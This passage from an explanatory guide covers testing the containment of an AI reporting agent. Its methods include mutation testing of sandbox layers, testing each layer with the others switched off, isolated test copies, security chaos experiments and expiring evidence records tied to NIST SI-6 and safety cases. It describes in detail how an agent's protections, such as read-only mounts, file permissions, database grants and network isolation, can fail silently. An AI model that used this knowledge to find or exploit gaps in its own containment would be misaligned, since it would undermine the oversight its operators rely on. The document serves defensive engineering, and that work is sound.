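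The last surviving mutant removed the setting that makes the folder of report templates read-only in the sandbox. The templates belong to an administrator and the agent runs as an ordinary Linux user, so the file permissions still blocked the write and the test correctly passed. But the company thought it had two protections, and no test would have detected that one was gone. If somebody later loosened the file permissions, the agent could overwrite the templates.

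### Testing each layer with the others off

To test both layers, the team builds four copies and has the agent attempt the same write in each:

| File permissions | Read-only mount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Linux refuses the write |
| Off | On | Linux refuses with "Read-only file system" |
| On | Off | Linux refuses with "Permission denied" |
| Off | Off | The write succeeds |

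The second and third rows each test one layer alone. The fourth, with both layers off, is a positive control for the whole setup. If the write still fails, something else is blocking it, and the team cannot attribute the refusals in the other rows to either layer.

For *n* layers, this method needs *n + 2* copies: one with every layer on, one with every layer off, and one for each layer with only that layer on. Five layers therefore need seven copies, while testing every combination would need 2^5 = 32. The method can miss faults that appear only when two particular layers are active together.

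The required error messages help identify which layer refused. Some of Hill's new tests were meant to check the program's arithmetic, but they passed because an older check had rejected the file for its out-of-date fingerprint. Hill rewrote those tests to require the exact list of reasons for refusal.

Layers can also fail together if they share a component. In Shaw's system, two policy engines evaluate each call, and the system refuses to decide if they disagree about which rules the call breaks. The engines share some code, including the code that reads network addresses and file paths, so a fault there can make both give the same wrong answer. Shaw made 108 mutants of the shared code, which are copies with small deliberate changes. For five mutants, the engines agreed, and only an expected answer written by a person exposed the fault. Another 38 mutants went undetected, although some of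 those changes may not have affected the code's behavior.

The reporting agent's launch script is a shared component of this kind because it sets both the Linux user and the mounts. The team should therefore add a mutant of the script that starts the agent as the administrator with no read-only mounts.

### Keeping the mutants contained

Some of these copies have no working protection, so the team should run only scripted attacks in them. To have an AI attacker search these copies for planted weaknesses later, the team needs the second sandbox described earlier.

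Each copy should have its own database, passwords that work nowhere else, and invented customers. Shaw started a private database, cache and policy engine for each run that tested all four interception points. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security requirements, tells organisations to minimise personal data in testing and suggests synthetic data as one way to do so.

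The copies also need a closed network. A server inside it can stand in for the internet, so the mutant with an open route still has something to connect to. In July, evaluation environments turned out to be online, which is a good reason to check this network from outside the copy before each run.

The most dangerous mistake is running a mutation on the live database, where a command that grants INSERT would create a real breach. The mutation program should check for a marker that exists only in disposable copies and stop if the marker is missing. Its login should also have no access to the live server.

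### Injecting faults into live systems

A copy of the system cannot show whether the live system's alarms work or whether staff respond to them. Security chaos engineering examines this by injecting faults into running systems, including production. It grew out of chaos engineering, in which companies such as Netflix shut down their own servers to see whether the service keeps working. The O'Reilly book chapter *Security Chaos Experiments* distinguishes these experiments, which are meant to produce new information, from tests, which check for an outcome the team already knows to look for.

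*Controlled Chaos* (Shortridge, 2019) suggests swapping the certificates that services use to prove their identity. Every transaction should then fail, and if any succeeds, some service isn't checking certificates properly. ChaoSlingr, an early open-source tool for such experiments, had separate programs to identify a target, inject the fault and log what happened, according to a guide from TechTarget. In an interview with TechTarget, Rinehart, who helped develop the tool, recommends starting with small manual exercises. Rinehart also advises making each change with a script, so that the team knows exactly what it changed and can easily undo it.

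The company should be selective about which faults it injects into the live system. Swapping certificates should stop traffic, causing an outage rather than a leak. But removing the protection on the live orders table would expose real orders, and the agent might write to them before the experiment ended.

Two experiments carry less risk. The company can stop the heartbeat service and check that the agent refuses to start. It can also give the agent permission to insert rows into the marker table, then measure how soon the event trigger starts the tests, the team receives an alert and the program blocks the agent's login. An independent timer should revoke the permission after ten minutes, in case the experiment's own program crashes. Staff will lose access to the agent for a while, so the company should choose a quiet hour.

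### A record that expires

One successful round of mutation testing doesn't protect the suite for long, because tests can decay in all the ways described earlier. The company can keep a record of when each test last proved that it could fail:

| Claim about the agent | Tests | Owner | Last caught a mutant | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot change rows | Direct writes, new functions, new views | Database team | 28 November | 28 December |
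| It cannot reset sequences | Calls to `setval` | Database team | 3 December | 2 January |
| It cannot change templates | Mount alone, file permissions alone | Platform team | 3 December | 2 January |
| It cannot reach the internet | Connections by name and by address | Network team | Never | Untested |

Each claim here expires 30 days after its tests last caught a mutant. If a claim has several tests, the 30 days run from the oldest of their most recent catches, so that one working test doesn't mask another that has stopped working. After that, the claim counts as untested even if its tests pass every day. The owner must rerun the mutants, or the company must stop telling auditors that it has tested the claim. The network test in the last row had passed for months without ever catching a mutant.

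The record also has to cover new protections. Hill's score fell from 100% to 97% when a new feature added 12 refusals, because some of them had no tests. The build now fails if the score drops below 99%. An earlier version of this rule caught a check that Hill had added without testing.

The build should also compare the number of mutants with an expected count. Hill showed that merging four refusals into one shared function would reduce the number of mutants and could raise the score, even though the tests covered less.

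Hill's 143 mutants took less than six minutes to run on an ordinary computer, but mutants that start databases and sandboxes take longer. If the company's suite takes ten minutes, running it against 20 mutants one after another takes 200 minutes. The team could run all of them every weekend, and rerun individual mutants whenever somebody changes the matching protection or test.

#### SI-6 and safety cases

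Control SI-6 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to verify that chosen security functions work correctly. The organisation can do this at startup or restart, on command, at regular intervals, or in some combination of these. It must alert designated staff when a test fails. If it finds an anomaly, it must shut the system down, restart it or take another action chosen in advance. The reporting agent's startup check, hourly probes and automatic login block would fit this control well.

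Organisations apply SI-6 differently. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires verification at least once a month, according to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*. With monthly checks, a lasting fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The U.S. Department of Education's *System and Information Integrity Standards* (2025) lists the control only for high-impact systems.

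SI-6 does not explicitly require evidence that the verification would detect a fault, so an organisation could run a vacuous test every month and believe it had complied. An auditor could check for this using the dates in the company's record.

The record could also support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some AI safety researchers have proposed safety cases that update as new test results arrive. The company could link the relevant rows of the record to its statement that the agent cannot write. If one of those rows expired, the safety case would immediately list the statement as unsupported, and the owner would have to review it.

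Automatic updates keep the evidence in a safety case current, but people still have to check its argument. If the company had left sequences out of its safety case, every linked test could have passed even though the agent could reset the order counter.
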